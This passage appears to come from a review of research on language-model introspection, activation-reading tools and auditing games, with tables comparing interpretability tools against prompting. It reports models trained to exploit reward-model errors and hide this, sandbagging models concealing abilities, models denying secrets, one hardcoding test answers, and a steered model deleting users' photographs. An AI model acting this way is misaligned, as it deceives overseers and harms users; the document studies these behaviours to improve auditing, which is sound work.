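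This is a serious problem for the claim that these models monitor their own states in particular. Pearson-Vogel's finding that a false description of the intervention worked at least as well as the true one also counts against that claim. But the models were also sensitive to the wording of the task, and they may never have learned how an injection differs from an instruction. Zou and colleagues report some evidence for the claim. When they replaced one of the labelled tokens with the concept's word, the models rarely identified its position, although they could locate an injection of the same concept. But one unusual word is a much milder change than an order to be obsessed with something.

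Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective access if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate second-order process, which they say only mechanistic work can provide. They don't think Macar's circuit is conclusive evidence of one, because it could be a general detector of anything unusual. The dispute is partly about what to call introspection, but it matters to developers because such a detector couldn't distinguish tampering with the network from a strange prompt.

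In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller of Eleos AI reviews a year of this research. Shiller reports that existing experiments gave "fairly messy" results when rerun on a wide range of models, and that other factors could explain much of what looks like introspection. Shiller concludes that these factors generally weaken the case for introspection, though not decisively. The most promising candidates are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders can't inject anything into them. Shiller therefore puts the burden on researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different. This is reasonable, since the 20 percent result for Claude is still the most famous in the field and no outsider can repeat it.

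### Injected pain

The experiments so far mostly used neutral concepts such as bread, but whether a model would report a state resembling pain matters more for AI welfare. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

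Ferrara compared the answers with three controls. The first had no injection, and the second injected random directions that disrupted the model's output as much as the pain direction did. In the third, the model reread its own altered answer without any injection, because the text of a gloomy answer alone could reveal the injected emotion.

The models almost never reported the pain. Across 52,920 reports from the smaller models, the share of trials in which only the injected state led to the right emotion was below 2.5 percent in 106 of 108 conditions and below 3.9 percent in the other two. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

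The models may have been unable to report the state because the injection had ended before the question, so Ferrara repeated the test with the direction active throughout the question and the reply. At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9 percent of trials, and Qwen2.5-32B without further training always said that nothing had changed. The table shows the results at a higher dose. The "adapter" is a small addition to the weights that removes the trained habit of denying feelings.

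| Model | Names pain in itself (%) | Names pain in a neutral text by someone else (%) | Unsteered model reads the steered answer as pain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 2.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 3.9 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Llama reported pain in itself 37.8 percent of the time under steering, but the same steering made it find pain just as often in someone else's neutral text, so the steering was affecting everything the model wrote. Injected sadness and fear did change some self-reports beyond this general effect. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B named injected fear in itself 37.2 percent of the time and in the neutral text 7.5 percent of the time.

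The state was still present when the models failed to report it. A probe could tell injected pain from injected sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy at the point where the report began. The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 percent of trials under the pain direction and 29 percent under sadness. When Ferrara trained models to report the injected states, they got every new task right. But the training hardly helped with directions it hadn't included, so the models learned to report particular states rather than to introspect in general.

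Researchers named the direction after the sentences they used to find it, and the name may not describe what the direction does inside a model, so these results don't show that the models hide suffering. In a test on Llama, steering along it produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid", and none of 160 completions mentioned physical pain. "Pain" may therefore be a poor description of the state, which would make the models' failure to name it less surprising. But they could still have reported that something had changed, and they usually said that nothing had. The state was making the model delete people's photographs, and an interviewer who took a calm answer as evidence that nothing was wrong would have missed it.

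### Limits of steering and probes

Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any that occurs in training or use. Rubin's main experiment used a vector four times the size of typical activations, and many of Lederman and Mahowald's strongest injections made the replies incoherent. A model might detect a disturbance that large but miss a subtle change that arises in ordinary use. It might also have better access to natural states than to artificial ones, so a failure to report an injection doesn't prove that it can't introspect.

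Steering can also produce a correct report without going through the state that the report describes. Concept leakage is the simplest example. Morris and Plunkett call the general problem causal bypassing. They regard the detection question as the best existing protection against it, because the direction for bread isn't directly connected to the idea of receiving an injection. Reports of emotion lack this protection because a direction for sadness is likely to make a model write sad things about itself.

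A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Rubin's probe found the altered sentence even in an untrained network, which could not have reported anything. Martorell found that asking a model about a state can change that state, so it also matters when the reading is taken.

A probe or direction can measure different things at different layers. Ferrara quoted the same insults and threats in different settings and measured how strongly they activated the pain direction in each. In Qwen2.5-32B, harm aimed at the assistant produced the strongest response in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. In the later layers, harm aimed at a coworker or at the user usually produced a stronger response. A researcher who measured only a late layer could mistake a conversation about harm to someone else for distress in the model.

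Tracing a circuit has a similar weakness. The transcoders in Macar's study are trained approximations, and Zou and colleagues point out that transcoder features may not exactly match the model's own computation.

More natural states would make the tests more realistic, but a model could again work out its report from the text. Lindsey induced a mild state by telling Claude to think about aquariums while it copied out an unrelated sentence, and the concept appeared in its activations. But if Claude later reported that it had been thinking about aquariums, this would not show that it had detected the state, because it could have inferred the answer from the instruction.

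## Do internal tools reveal more than prompting does?

Reading a model's activations takes more access and more work than prompting it, so it is worth doing only if it reveals something that prompting would miss. Researchers have tested this by giving investigators the same task but different tools and comparing how often they succeed. Internal tools have worked better in some of these comparisons, but prompting has more often worked as well or better.

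### Three tools that put activations into words

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and lists which features from a fixed dictionary are active in it. A person or a language model gives each feature a label, such as "AI regulation", based on the texts that activate it most.

An activation oracle takes activations and a plain-language question as input and outputs an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one to find a secret word that a model had been trained never to write.

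A natural-language autoencoder takes in a single activation and gives out a free description of it, with no question asked. To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns the activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

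$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, as are claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

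Another problem, raised in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Anyone who had read the transcript could then have given the same answer. A fair test therefore needs a version of the outside-observer control that compares an investigator who has the tool with one who has only the text.

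### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The trainers know the right answer, so they can score the investigators' findings. Nobody can do this reliably with an ordinary chatbot.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a Claude model on documents about a fictional research paper that listed 52 errors in the systems that score chatbots' answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

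In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an AI agent the same task. The agent found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs when it had a natural-language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other internal tools. This is an advance because internal tools in earlier experiments had helped by leading investigators back to the training data.

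The result is also modest, because the success rate was still low and the researchers had widened the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The choice of layer mattered as well. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring systems. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, it often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help. The autoencoder did raise the success rate when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent then looked mainly in the data from later stages.

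Investigators can also fail when they use both kinds of method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game in which a team had to tell which models were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one of five models correctly using prompting and probes, and two of five once it could also train them.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third tailored its advice to a user of a particular gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without help from one other method.

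When the exchange was an ordinary request, information from the activations improved the guesses in most settings. The same information from the model before the secret training gave almost no help, so the useful signal came from the secret.

Prompting did better than internal tools when the exchange was a direct question about the secret. The best prompting methods had the model continue a partly written text, with success rates above 90 percent for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal tools also beat the plain transcript in those two settings, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. An investigator with internal tools therefore still needs a prompt that makes the model use the secret.

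In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models for that draft on a few hundred similar conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret in general. After mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the researchers concluded that the earlier success was unrealistic. A good result in an auditing game can therefore depend on how the audited model was trained.

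### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. To vary the training, they taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a weaker or stronger kind of training to stop the model from admitting it. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

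An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the published averages over all the models.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5 |
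| One of three other ways of sampling text, with the agent writing the prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Continuations of plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0 |
| User messages written by the audited model, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Replies with a preset opening, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6 |
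| Steering towards honesty | Mechanistic | 22.3 |

None of the other four internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, matched the three best prompting methods. But those prompting methods only worked well with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without that helper, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. AuditBench therefore measures both how much information a tool provides and how well an agent uses it. Internal tools might also do better with more support.

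How much a tool helped depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training. When a helper model wrote the prompts, having document-trained models continue plain text revealed the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs, probably in part because the task resembled their training. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then given the stronger concealment training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

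Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two helper-assisted prompting methods. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find it, but having the model write user messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

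Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the agent missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. A confession obtained by changing activations is still a self-report and needs the same checks as any other.

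A model may also be unable to confess a hidden behaviour because it is unaware of it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) suggest in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that this is true of some AuditBench models.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In all these games, researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested similar tools on behaviour that had arisen without such training, using the prompt-editing experiments from CHIVE. A predictor read a transcript from Gemma-3-27B and estimated the probability that a given edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. It assessed 1,294 such claims, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one internal tool.

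The score in the table is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
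| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The result was the same when the transcripts came from Qwen3-8B, and also after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings to make each tool more useful.

The tool outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they lacked a link between the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural-language autoencoder, using 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. A judge model found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of them, or 0.6 percent. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones, and adding them to the transcript barely improved the predictions.

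In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch tend to set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, the predictor had identified that the name appeared only in that setting.

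Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the contrast with auditing games. Narrow training can leave a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually a visible part of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar with planted hints. They used an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Accuracy stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training. Giving the autoencoder information from more layers and earlier tokens didn't help, although both changes improved its performance on other tasks. They suggest that activations may contain little information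 about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

One important limit of the CHIVE comparison is that the tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change them, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. But changing activations is the best internal method for finding causes. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often.

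The test also favours behavioural evidence, because the right answer is the result of a prompt edit, and anyone who can make the edit doesn't need a prediction. Investigators want internal tools mostly for questions that no edit can settle, and a tool that fails this test might still answer those. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless consider failure a bad sign, which seems fair, since there is little reason to trust a tool to find hidden causes if it can't identify a visible one.

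Defenders of the tools say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which an investigator can then test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered, which led researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the same paper, and asked them to guess the causes. For every model and behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But the people who wrote these descriptions already knew the causes, so the test may have been easier than a real investigation.

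### States that a model doesn't mention

The case for internal tools is stronger for finding out what a model registered while it was working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs on 26 percent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The model hardly ever mentioned its suspicions in these tests.

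Nobody can check those figures against the model's actual beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered the model away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use. Because this last check edits the prompt, it shows how prompting and internal tools can support each other.

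The percentages aren't probabilities, because one suspicious description among 50 was enough to flag a transcript. In a test involving blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. But prompting has a weakness that more samples can't fix, because a model asked afterwards whether the conversation was a test can reread it and work out an answer that may differ from what it registered at the time.

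The same tools can sometimes extract information that a model can't put into words. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either. Someone auditing a small model could therefore give the text to a stronger model instead, but a developer doesn't have that option when auditing its best model.

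### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors often have only black-box access to a model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors also need white-box and "outside-the-box" access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and activations and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its training data.

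One argument for internal tools is the identification problem, which is that no finite set of prompts can rule out a failure. Auditors who see only the final output can't tell whether it comes from the model or from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the cause. Further training can also bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

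Casper and colleagues also give an example about flattery, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model probably can't be making that adjustment. This would be better evidence than any number of balanced answers, but only if the auditor has good reason to think that a better classifier wouldn't succeed. A successful classifier wouldn't prove that the model adjusts its answers, since a model may not use information that its activations contain.

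*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need and examines when they need more. Black-box tests work on systems of any design and carry less risk than tests that require deeper access. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong for models that behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

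The 2026 evidence is mixed. AuditBench and CHIVE weaken the argument that auditors need activations to find or explain unusual behaviour, at least with current tools, but not the argument for access to training data, which led investigators to the fictional paper and explained the Russian replies. "Black-box" methods also include some that customers can't normally use. The best methods in AuditBench depend on writing part of the model's reply or dropping the chat format, and Cywiński and colleagues class some of this as non-standard access. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would get results closer to the table's 35.5 percent than to its 58 percent.

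Developers mainly object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run internal tools on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

### Choosing a method

A thorough CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the computers that ran the model under study. Natural-language autoencoders cost much more to set up because they require training two copies of a model. Describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens, so doing this for every token of a long transcript is impractical. The table compares the two families on four questions an investigator might ask.

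| Question | Method | Access needed | Typical cost | What it can establish | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What caused this answer? | Prompting | Editing the prompt and sampling again | A few hundred responses, plus $1–2 for an AI investigator | Which parts of the prompt change the answer | Edits that change several things at once |
| | Internal tools | Reading activations and changing them | Running the model oneself, plus expert time | Which internal states change the answer | Steering that pushes the output directly |
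| Does the model have a stable tendency? | Prompting | Sampling in many situations | Hundreds to thousands of responses | How often the behaviour occurs in those situations | Real situations that the test leaves out or that look different from it |
| | Internal tools | Activations from many situations | A trained tool, then a reading for each situation | Candidate tendencies to confirm by prompting | Traces that only narrow training leaves |
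| Is there a hidden rule? | Prompting | Sampling, ideally with control over the system prompt | Repeated investigations with many varied prompts | Which requests trigger the behaviour | Several rules that fit the same pattern |
| | Internal tools | Activations, ideally with the training data | A trained tool, plus time to follow up its leads | Concepts that are active but absent from the prompt | Invented details and misread clues |
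| What state is the model in now? | Prompting | Ordinary chat | A few questions in several wordings | How the report varies with wording and context | Learned scripts and guesses from the text |
| | Internal tools | Reading activations and changing them | Finding and testing a direction, or training a tool | Whether a measured state is present and affects the report | A wrong label for the state, or a question that alters it |
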